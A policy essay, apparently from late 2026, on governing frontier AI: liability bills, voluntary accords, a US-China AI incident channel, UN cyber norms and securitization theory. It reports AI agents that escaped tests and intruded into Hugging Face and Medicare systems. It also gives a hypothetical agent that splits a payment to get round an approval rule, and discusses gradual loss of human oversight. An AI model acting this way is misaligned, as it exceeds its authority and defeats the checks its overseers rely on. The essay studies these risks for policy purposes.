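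Congress could change the offence by passing the AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer's choices about safeguards would matter more than what anyone intended the agent to do. Courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable, and the agencies' voluntary practices would be an obvious source for that standard.

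The threat of prison needs more care than the rest of the bill. "Had reason to know" is close to the test for negligence, and engineers who might go to prison for a misconfigured test could become reluctant to write down what went wrong. Civil liability would pay victims and put pressure on the company, with less risk of discouraging engineers from recording mistakes.

### Whether promises are worth having

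Voluntary promises are quick. The companies signed the Accord ten weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and its last December deadline falls about four months after the signing. By contrast, the rules under the 2022 US law on reporting cyber incidents are still not in force. Companies can also revise a promise when a new model makes an old control useless, whereas changing a statute may take years. The Accord acknowledges that codifying its steps may make sense over time.

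The record of the 2023 White House commitments is mixed. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites a review by MIT Technology Review that found, a year later, progress on red-teaming, cybersecurity and insider threats, but less on public reporting of what models can do and on ways for outsiders to report problems. Companies already had commercial reasons to protect their models, so the pledge may have contributed little to the progress. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories after the 2024 election whether they would keep their commitments, only some explicitly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

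Cooperation between competitors creates antitrust risk. The Accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly and set standards together, and plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination on the pace of AI development. Hawley opposes giving the companies an exemption because he doesn't want them to collude or write their own rules. Congress could avoid most of this risk by setting the standards itself or giving the job to an agency.

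Senator Andy Kim objects that voluntary measures are not enough to protect critical infrastructure, and this is hard to dispute. A hospital needs protection from every developer whose agent could reach it, and only six companies have signed. But Congress can still build on promises made now, provided that outsiders can see whether the companies keep them. No company has to publish its auditor's findings by any of the dates announced in December. If the signatories at least named their auditors and published a summary of what each one tested, customers could compare the companies, and the FTC would have specific claims to check.

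## Agreements and hotlines between states

A government that finds an intruder in its power grid may have only hours to decide whether another state is attacking it. If the intruder is an AI agent that escaped from a test, the evidence could still suggest an attack by the agent's home state, because the traffic comes from servers there and the techniques look professional. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. It could help with this problem, but the two governments have published almost nothing about how it would work.

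### How an accident can look like an attack

Suppose an agent under test at a US company breaks into the control systems of a Chinese electricity supplier. China's rules give the supplier one hour to report a serious incident, so the Chinese government would soon know about the intrusion, though not its cause. If Chinese officials ask whether the US government is responsible, US officials may not know, since no federal law generally requires the developer to report what its agent did, and the developer may not have noticed. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to conclude that its own agents were probably behind it.

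The researcher Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 November that it is "unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other" that no deliberate attack was under way. The Straits Times quotes this warning in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

Assurance is difficult because a government that had ordered the attack would also blame a runaway agent. A denial is more believable if it comes with something an attacker would not want to give up. US officials could get the developer to stop the agent, and they could tell China which machines it entered and which passwords it stole, and hand over part of the transcript. This would reveal something about what US models can do, so officials might hesitate even if they were telling the truth.

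AI can also mislead a government about what others are doing. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), from China's state broadcaster CCTV, relays a CNN report that US forces prepared to board a merchant ship after an intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo as nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer checked the intelligence report and found that AI had helped to produce it. A channel for AI incidents could help in such a case, but only if "incident" covers mistakes by militaries as well as companies.

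### The September agreement in two versions

The US and Chinese governments agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the US delegation complained about misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese delegation objected to US limits on chip exports. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, not from the agencies that usually negotiate on technical AI governance. In November 2024, the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

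When they met in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In July, Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the US delegation.

Xi's visit to Washington in September produced the incident channel. On the day the visit ended, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. The written commitments appeared within a day and are very short.

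The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), gives the US text. As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), it states that the US and China "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "SI", planned the next exchange by November, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also reported the dialogue and the channel, but used the term "AI" and said the countries had agreed to establish the dialogue.

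The United States and China disagreed publicly about what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House claimed both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The disagreement does little harm, since both texts plainly refer to the same technology.

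A difference over the purpose of the talks may matter more. At a press briefing on 28 September, a foreign reporter suggested that the new mechanism mostly reflected US thinking because it covered only safety and warnings between particular parties, whereas China had favoured a broader approach with ethical guidelines and human control. etnet's *《中美關係》中國外交部：願同美方通過人工智能政府間對話等渠道保持溝通* reports that the spokesman for China's foreign ministry, Guo Jiakun, did not dispute this. He said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States.

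### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the US plans more fully on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that each government would use the channel to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. China's public summary of the September agreement did not list testing or human judgment as subjects, so they may have been US hopes more than a shared agenda.

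In Bessent's description, the model's home state makes contact first. That would work if the developer had noticed the problem and told its government. But at Hugging Face the victim noticed first, so a victim's government also needs to be able to ask questions through the channel. Open-weight models make it even harder to decide whose incident it is. If a criminal in a third country runs the Chinese model Kimi K3, the model's developer has no logs, and Beijing may never hear about it.

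The next talks took place around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. Before the summit, Chen Xu, the Chinese official who chaired APEC's preparatory meetings, announced that members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, reported in UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, Xi called for more coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. The account also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted soon afterwards that the United States had not yet published its own account.

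Trump's remarks are hard to reconcile. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts his warning that regulation could hamper innovation with Xi's call for human control. But UDN reports that Trump told Fox News afterwards that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety and would work on the rules together. He also told NBC they had agreed that at least some minimal limits would be good. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張, in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*, so they had not agreed on much. Perhaps Trump would accept limits agreed with Xi but not rules from an international body.

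The most specific result concerned military AI. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This is broader than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included it, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how it would work. Human involvement could be as little as an officer approving a strike after looking at a screen for ten seconds, which is probably not what most people would want. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders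 under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

None of these accounts of the Shenzhen meeting describes progress on the incident channel, and it is unclear whether the channel exists. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society in the United States, told CCTV in early October that he understood it was already operating, but Bessent said in November that the two sides were still setting it up. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

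### What the channel still lacks

Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global policy work, has compared the idea of an AI channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. The original was a secure telegraph link that only carried messages. It opened in August 1963, less than a year after poor communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. In 1971 the two governments also agreed which nuclear accidents they would report and what they would do about them. The AI channel is much less developed than that, as is the part of a 2015 US–China cyber agreement that dealt with requests for help.

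| Agreement | Which events | Who handles them | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet nuclear accidents agreement, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war | The two governments, mainly over the hotline | Immediate notice, and the weapon's owner tries to make it harmless |
| US–China cyber agreement, 2015 | Requests for help with malicious cyber activity | Law enforcement and security agencies, with a hotline for disputes | A timely reply and cooperation, within each country's laws |
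| US–China AI channel, 2026 | "SI incidents" or "AI-related incidents", undefined | Not announced | Not announced |

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. These need different treatment. The United States would be unlikely to warn China about the theft of a model if it suspected Chinese spies. The US agencies' definition of a control incident would take too long to apply in an urgent channel, because it depends on whether anyone instructed the agent. It would be better to base alerts on what the agent reached. Either government could send an alert if an AI system might have entered the other's critical infrastructure or government networks, even if nobody yet knew why.

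Nobody has announced who will staff the channel. The Treasury leads the talks for the United States, but it doesn't run the country's cyber defences. The State Department already has a 24-hour centre that exchanges messages with Moscow about nuclear risks and, since 2013, serious cyber incidents. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Russia about interference in the US election. An existing, well-staffed link can therefore carry a cyber warning, but the recipient may not act on it.

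The government that receives an alert may not answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over its coast, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. The two governments would therefore need to agree in advance on what happens after an alert. They could begin with modest commitments, such as confirming receipt within an hour, preserving the relevant logs and telling the other side when the agent has stopped. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Regular tests with invented incidents would fit that description.

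The US government can warn China about an intrusion by a US company's AI agent only if the company tells the government about it, however good the hotline's staff and procedures are. Requiring developers to report such intrusions would therefore improve the hotline more than better equipment would.

### What happened after the 2015 cyber agreement

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking US companies, and China responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. Facing possible US sanctions, China made a narrow deal with the United States on 25 September 2015. Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help, hold ministerial talks twice a year and set up a hotline for disputes over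 those requests.

The promise did not cover spying for government purposes. It would not have forbidden the theft of personnel records on more than 20 million people, which the US government had discovered earlier that year and which officials attributed to China.

In June 2016, the security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. The compromises it observed by these groups had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than ten by May 2016. However, the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye thought that military reforms in China, public exposure of the hackers and US pressure had all contributed. It could count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the decline may reflect hackers getting better at hiding.

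The improvement did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, accused China of going well beyond the agreement, although he acknowledged that attacks were much less frequent than before it. A month later US prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a hacking campaign that had continued into 2018. China denied stealing trade secrets. The governments had last publicly promised to use the hotline in October 2017, and the ministerial talks apparently lapsed after that. There is little public evidence of what the hotline achieved.

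The agreement probably reinforced a decline that other pressures had started. It is a mildly encouraging precedent for the AI channel, which is less demanding because neither side has to give up anything it wants to do. But a criminal case ended the 2014 working group, and a dispute over chips could end the AI dialogue too. The US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and NDTV reports that China had threatened countermeasures.

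Outsiders could at least count intrusions after 2015, but they will have no similar way to judge a secret alert channel unless the governments publish some information about it, if only the number of tests and alerts each year.

### Whether the UN norms cover a runaway agent

In 2015, UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, proposed eleven voluntary norms for states. One is that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by cyber means. If a US developer's AI agent attacks an Australian server from a data centre in Texas, the norm seems at first sight to make the US government responsible for dealing with the attack.

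The word "knowingly" limits the norm. A later UN group explained in 2021 that the norm applies once a state is aware of the wrongful act or another state has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable steps to investigate and deal with the act, but it isn't expected to monitor everything on its networks. OpenAI's agent opened the Medicare files in June, and there is no public sign that the US government knew at the time. If the government didn't know, it can't have breached the norm then.

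The term "internationally wrongful" is a bigger obstacle. In international law, an act is wrongful only if it breaches a state's obligations and is attributable to that state. A private company's conduct usually isn't attributable to a state unless the government instructed, directed or controlled it, and nobody instructed a runaway agent. The 2021 explanation appears to use the term more loosely, since it also covers private actors who misuse a state's territory. A sensible reading is that the term covers acts that would have been wrongful if the state had done them. Disabling a hospital's computers surely would qualify, but reading government files is a less clear case because international law doesn't plainly prohibit spying. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had accessed individual patients' records.

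An older case suggests how a state might be responsible for harm it did not order. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines. In 1949 it still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. By analogy, if a government learned that a company's agent was inside a foreign power grid and said nothing, it could be responsible for failing to warn the other country, though not for the intrusion.

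So the norm probably covers how a government responds once it learns of a runaway agent, not the developer's original mistake. This makes an incident channel more valuable, because once the victim's government has sent a notice, the home state can't claim that it didn't know. The 2021 group also stressed that such a notice is not in itself an accusation, which should make it easier to send. But the norm also gives governments a reason not to make developers report their agents' intrusions, since a government without those reports will seldom know enough to have to act.

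Governments often suspect each other of ignoring the norms. In 2024, US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some US infrastructure for at least five years, but China denied it. US officials who believe the report would be slow to accept a Chinese assurance that an intruder in the same networks was only a runaway AI agent.

States outside the US–China talks could use the directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber incidents that the UN has kept since 2024. More than 100 states have joined it. The directory isn't designed for AI, but a technical contact in Kenya or Brazil could still use it to ask where a strange intrusion came from.

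### What allies can share

Allies can exchange sensitive details as well as alerts. The UK signed a memorandum on AI with Australia in May 2026 and a partnership with Canada in October. The Canadian partnership can use Five Eyes channels, which already have cleared staff, secure equipment and agreed rules for handling secrets. A British tester who found a dangerous weakness in a model could tell a Canadian colleague the details, whereas a message to Beijing would probably have to leave them out.

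The testing institutes also share methods through their renamed international network. Its founding members in 2024 included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Kenya, the European Union and four of the Five Eyes countries, but not China. In 2025 several members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, and the British institute led the cybersecurity part. The exercise was mainly about how to run such tests, so it produced few findings about the models. It was still useful preparation because countries that measure models' hacking ability in the same way can understand each other's warnings.

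Close ties don't solve the problem of missing information. The British–Australian memorandum was about a month old when OpenAI's agent opened the Medicare files, and it could not have helped while OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion. States that trust each other also need these arrangements less than rivals do, because a misunderstanding is most dangerous between rivals. Australia was never likely to mistake OpenAI's agent for a US attack. Even CCTV, China's state broadcaster, described the intrusion as the work of an AI acting on its own, though Chinese officials might have been less ready to accept that explanation if the files had been Chinese.

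### Proposals for a wider agreement

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which several heads of state issued in September 2026, addresses the models themselves, not only communication after something goes wrong. Such a joint statement can show companies and larger powers that other countries object to the risks they are taking. It doesn't bind developers, though, and the United States and China, which host most of them, would have to enforce any real limits.

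The UK's planned "Manchester Compact" would involve both the US and China, since Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree it in 2027. His proposed guardrails include prompt incident reporting. The G20 also includes Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so the Compact could connect the allied arrangements to the US–China talks.

The 2015 cyber agreement offers a model. Less than two months after Obama and Xi made their promise about trade secrets, G20 leaders adopted nearly the same one at their summit in Turkey. If the United States and China could agree on what counts as a serious AI incident, the other members could adopt that definition at the Manchester summit, along with a commitment to warn any country whose systems an AI agent has entered. This would be modest compared with a treaty limiting AI development, but The Straits Times quotes Chan as calling an arms control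 treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

The G20 works by consensus, so any member can block a text. According to VOA, Trump said at the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A duty to warn other countries might avoid that objection, because each government would remain free to regulate its own developers. China may prefer to work through the UN or the international AI organisation it recently founded. Burnham's best chance of agreement is probably to ask for the incident definition first and leave the broader guardrails to members willing to go further.

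## Where the security frame helps and where it distorts

Classified tests, early access for defenders, rapid incident reports and hotlines suit a government that sees frontier AI mainly as a danger to national security. This view, the security frame, affects which harms officials look for, who decides what to do about them, and how much the public is allowed to know. Political scientists have studied such framing since the 1990s, mostly with suspicion.

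### Securitization theory

The main theory of securitization comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of researchers around Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver. Their 1998 book with Jaap de Wilde, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, uses "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat so grave and urgent that the normal rules should not apply.

Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains how securitization works. Someone with authority, such as a minister, claims that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, usually the state, and asks for emergency measures such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force. An audience, which may be the public or a small political elite, accepts or rejects the claim. Until the audience accepts it, the minister has made only a "securitizing move".

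In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver compared calling an issue a security problem to making a promise or naming a ship, because saying the words is itself the act. A minister who does this claims a special right to deal with the issue. Wæver warned that people in power can use this to take control of an issue, since in practice elites decide what counts as a security problem.

A claim that something is a security threat can succeed whether or not it is true. In Critical Legal Thinking's example, traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism, but governments have suspended civil rights and fought wars over terrorism while treating road deaths as ordinary policy. Terrorism was still a real danger, so showing that a government has securitized AI doesn't show that it is wrong about the danger.

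The Copenhagen School generally prefers ordinary politics, where opponents can argue and legislatures can amend proposals. Some critics disagree and say climate change is so serious that governments should securitize it to mobilise enough resources. Someone who thinks AI could escape human control might make the same argument about AI.

The 1998 book briefly considered the Pentagon's warnings about hackers and dismissed them as having no wider effect on security. In *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School*, Hansen and Nissenbaum (2009) argued that this judgement was out of date, because the United States now had a national strategy for cyberspace and a NATO-backed cyber defence centre had opened in Estonia. Hansen and Nissenbaum also noticed that warnings about cyberattacks often described cascading disasters that had never happened. Sceptics could therefore call the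 warnings exaggerated, though believers could reply that the stakes were too high to ignore them.

Hansen and Nissenbaum also described "technification", which makes a political choice look like a neutral matter for experts. The NSA's threshold for covered frontier models shows the problem, because a test can measure how many systems a model breaks into, but someone still has to decide what number is too high.

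### How well the theory fits frontier AI

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analyses 25 statements about AI from US government bodies, technical experts and the media. It finds two kinds of security language in the government texts. Government bodies use threat-based language to name an adversary and call for exceptional action. They use risk-based language to identify conditions that could lead to harm and argue for precautions, often through ordinary regulation.

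A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence mentions China 696 times. Militarization made up about 11 per cent of the themes that researchers marked in the report, and regulation 3 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, militarization made up 2 per cent and regulation 20 per cent. Counting themes is crude, and a national security commission will write more about rivals. But distinguishing militarization from regulation is useful, because a government can take a danger seriously without organising its policy around an enemy.

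Most of the scientific statements presented AI as a threat to humanity rather than to one country. A threat to humanity gives rival states a reason to slow down together, but if the main danger is that a rival gets ahead, each state has a reason to speed up.

The clearest exceptional measure so far is the US directive of June 2026 against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defence think tank RUSI, the commerce secretary sent it on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch. The speed, the appeal to national security and the lack of a published standard all fit the theory. But the Commerce Department appears to have used an existing power under export law, so the directive was more an unusual use of the rules than a suspension of them.

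The theory fits most other measures badly. Executive Order 14409 relies on developers to volunteer and disclaims any licensing power, the White House Accord is voluntary, and the British government declined a power to shut down dangerous AI. If these governments had accepted that there was an emergency, they would presumably have claimed more power.

In the early 2025 essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht gave some reasons for such restraint. Private investors were already funding US progress in AI, and Trump's allies in the technology industry disliked government intervention. Leicht thought an external shock could still change this. Mythos Preview, which arrived a year later, was arguably such a shock, but it led to a mostly voluntary system with one forceful intervention.

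Security arguments can also justify less regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines what AI companies told the Trump administration as it prepared its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that economic and national security interests were "best served by policies that enhance technological dynamism and open markets". If national survival depends on leading in AI, any rule that slows developers looks dangerous. Normal rules still give way to an emergency, as the theory predicts, but industry gains freedom instead of the state gaining power.

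Other scholars, often grouped as the Paris School, look for securitization in routine procedures as well as dramatic speeches. The NSA's classified benchmark suits their approach better, since it could become a permanent part of how companies release models even if no one declares an emergency. But plenty of AI policy needs no securitization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers routinely report test results to governments.

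### Six harms

The table shows what four tools of cyber policy would do about six harms. The harms differ in who causes them and whether anyone attacks a computer system.

| Harm | Tests of hacking ability | Early access | Cyber incident reporting | Hotline between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital | Warn that models can do it | Helps if repairs reach the hospital | Warns other hospitals | Helps little, unless a state seems responsible |
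| Someone steals a model's weights | Show which models need most protection | Adds accounts to protect | Helps to limit the damage | Helps little, since the other state may be the thief |
| An agent makes unauthorised payments without any intrusion | Miss it | Helps very little | Usually misses it | Doesn't help |
| People gradually lose oversight of AI that builds AI | Give one early sign | Usually comes too late | Has no single event to report | Could carry a warning if someone noticed |
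| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Miss it | Helps if testers also check biology | Usually comes too late | Could help states respond |
| A benefits system treats one group unfairly | Miss it | Doesn't help | Misses it | Doesn't help |

Cyber policy works best in the hospital case, but even there testing the model gives an incomplete picture. Hurel cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that automated most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. The group used a commercially available model and built its own software around it. Skilled attackers can therefore still do serious damage with a model below an official threshold.

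Early access for software makers helps the hospital only after it installs their fixes. Executive Order 14409 is also meant to give operators of critical infrastructure better defensive tools, possibly including frontier models. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order doesn't address whether these organisations have the staff to run such tools safely. A small hospital with two IT workers would probably benefit more from automatic updates. Hurel similarly worries that attention to frontier AI may distract from basics such as secure logins and resistance to phishing.

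The second row is mixed because none of the four tools stops a thief from copying weights, which a developer has to prevent with its own security. Sharing a model early can add to the risk, because each new partner gives attackers another account to try. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Project Glasswing began. The group isn't known to have taken the weights.

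An AI agent can cause harm without hacking anything, for example by making unauthorised payments. Suppose a hospital lets an agent pay suppliers up to £10,000 at a time without approval. The agent receives an invoice for £40,000 and uses its valid login to pay it in four parts, although the hospital's rules require a manager to approve the full amount. The US agencies would probably call this a control incident, but most cyber reporting laws would not cover it, because the agent harmed no system or data. The hospital's accountant or bank is more likely than a cybersecurity agency to notice the payments.

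The old computer security principle of "least privilege", which means giving each user or program only the access it needs, would help here. If the payment system refused to pay any invoice in parts, the agent couldn't split a payment, whatever it tried. So cybersecurity engineering can be useful even when the tests, reports and hotlines are not.

Loss of oversight is harder because nothing may go wrong at any particular moment. Engineers at an AI company might at first read every change that an AI system makes to the software for training the next model. A year later they might read one change in ten, and then only summaries written by another AI system. Nobody could say on which day the company should have filed an incident report. The hacking tests that UK AISI's directors cited to Burnham give an early sign, but they don't measure how much of the work people still check. To learn that,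 a government would have to ask the company what share of changes its engineers review and how often they find mistakes. A review shortly before release would come too late, since the company would already have used the model to build its successor.

A threshold based on hacking ability also misses models that could help with biological weapons. Early access to these models would still be valuable if the testers included biologists, because the developer could block dangerous answers before launch. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that protects everyone who installs it. The closest may be screening orders for synthetic DNA, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention as a national measure that would also make other countries safer. Screening would have to be run by people who understand laboratories, and cyber agencies mostly don't employ them.

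All four tools fail when applied to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority's risk-scoring system used nationality as a factor, and officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. There was no intruder, and the computers ran as their operators had set them up to. To find such bias, someone has to compare the system's errors across groups. The people affected also need an explanation and a way to appeal.

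The harms aren't equally likely or serious, so these results aren't a score. Criminals already attack hospitals regularly, while nobody knows how likely a gradual loss of oversight is. But the four tools clearly work best when there is an attacker, a computer system to protect and a recognisable event.

### What the frame offers

The best argument for the security frame is that its institutions already exist. On 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the executive order, CISA used a power it already had to change how federal agencies repair software flaws. A new body for finding biased AI systems would have needed a budget, staff and probably a law before it could issue orders.

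The frame also gives governments something to measure. Earlier rules often relied on the computing power that developers used to train a model. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticises a US framework from January 2025 that used training compute and chip performance to decide what counted as the frontier. It argues that AI security policy has never settled on a lasting definition of the harm it should prevent. Testing whether a model can take over a simulated company network comes much closer to measuring a real harm than counting the calculations used to train it. The risk is that officials will concentrate on hacking because they have good tests for it, rather than because it is the most serious problem.

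Existing legal powers are a weaker argument for the security frame. The Commerce Department acted quickly in June but gave little explanation. Hurel points out that the EU's AI Office gets its powers over models from published articles of the AI Act. Governments can therefore get access to models without treating the decision as a national security matter.

Security might also give rival states something to agree on. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite biological weapons as a precedent. The United States ended its programme partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, which also made other countries safer. States later negotiated a ban. By the same logic, the US government might make companies guard their model weights because it fears China, and so also keep the models from criminals everywhere.

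That precedent is encouraging, but it may be unusual. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also cite research by Nathan Sears, who blamed great-power rivalry for the failure of past attempts to treat global dangers as threats to humanity. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares AI policy in the United States, the EU and China, and finds that all three talk about safety, risk and accountability but that their regulatory frameworks remain "mutually unintelligible". Governments therefore seem most likely to find common ground on harms they all fear, such as a biological attack or an uncontrolled AI agent in a power grid, and much less likely to find it where an AI system would give one of them a military advantage.

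Leicht adds that some safety advocates talk about security for a tactical reason. Republicans in the United States may be unwilling to regulate a commercial technology but willing to make a strategic one more reliable. He warns that other supporters have their own interests, since leading developers can use close ties to the government to keep out new competitors and defence companies can win contracts. These motives don't make the security risks unreal, but they are a reason to look for evidence beyond these groups' predictions.

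### Objections and replies

Some defenders of the security frame accept that the US threshold is too narrow. One is Mahmood (2026), who wrote *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He calls the release of frontier models "national security events", but thinks it would be a mistake to fixate on hacking. The government could add thresholds for biology and for AI systems that do AI research. This would close the gap on biological weapons and might give earlier warning about the loss of oversight. It would not address harms involving payments or the benefits system, because an organisation can cause those with a cheap, ordinary model.

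Another objection is that security policy assumes an outside enemy. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), for example, is about defending AI from "sophisticated adversaries", and one of its priorities is deterring hostile nations. In *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern*, a practitioner who came from the Australian defence department worries that people are so busy protecting AI labs that they may ignore whether the technology itself is secure.

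Several security organisations now take a broader view. *Off Target* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), treats alignment as a national security challenge. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends that AI companies dedicate computing power to safety research, including ways to control models and understand their inner workings. *AI National Security Scenarios* lists the gradual displacement of people from decision-making among its risks, alongside cyberattacks and war.

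Computer security has always been about more than attackers. Hansen and Nissenbaum trace concern about unpredictable computer systems back to the 1990s. They also describe a server failure at the Danish Medicines Agency in June 2007 that involved no enemy but left 20,000 people without their medication.

These replies show that the security frame can include dangers without an adversary, but they don't show that governments will act on those dangers. Wæver argued that the word "security" keeps its old link to the state and defence even when people broaden its meaning. The June order's threshold, which covers only hacking, supports his argument. The objection is more convincing against the agencies in charge than against computer security as a discipline.

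Secrecy is sometimes justified, and both Hurel and Biometric Update accept that some details may need to stay classified. But Biometric Update finds that the order does not require public criteria, an unclassified summary of results, outside review or a way to challenge a designation. These measures would reveal very little to a hacker. Hurel suggests that governments first agree on minimum disclosures, including what triggers a review, and leave formal standards until later.

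Secrecy also makes poor decisions harder to correct. Leicht warns that a government can dismiss its critics by saying that they haven't seen the classified evidence. Muller, writing for PRIO, similarly argues that Britain's reliance on technical experts and industry partners can narrow the debate. Secrecy is probably most damaging for the harms that security tools already miss. Claimants, journalists and employees are often the first to notice an unfair benefits system or a company that has stopped checking its AI's work, but they can't make much use of rules they aren't allowed to read.

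Securitization can be reversed, although Leicht thinks it cannot. Access to Mythos 5 returned within weeks, and the Wassenaar states eventually exempted defenders from their controls on hacking tools. But in both cases, the people affected knew about the restriction and could object to it. A classified threshold is harder to reverse because a developer may never learn why its model passed or failed.

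Critics also object that the order contains no new protection for privacy, civil liberties or people who suffer discrimination. A defender could answer that a cybersecurity measure doesn't need to provide these protections. This is a fair answer as long as other laws provide them and somebody enforces those laws. It is less reassuring if security practices spread to other areas. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) points out that military safety standards can set precedents for civilian systems, and warns that a national security approach will weaken the limits on acceptable risk.

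Security measures can also threaten civil liberties. To catch someone using a model to plan an attack, a developer has to inspect what its customers ask. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention the extreme case of mass surveillance, in which a government watches everyone to stop dangerous technology from emerging. The order does not require that, but if governments come to rely on developers' monitoring, they should limit how long companies keep the records and what officials may use them for.

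Komaitis (2026) raises the broadest objection in *Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age*, arguing that governments have long used exaggerated security fears to justify keeping data within their borders and tightening control of networks. He expects them to go further now that AI has made the danger real. He thinks this would make everyone less safe, since attackers can use a poorly defended system in one country to reach systems in others.

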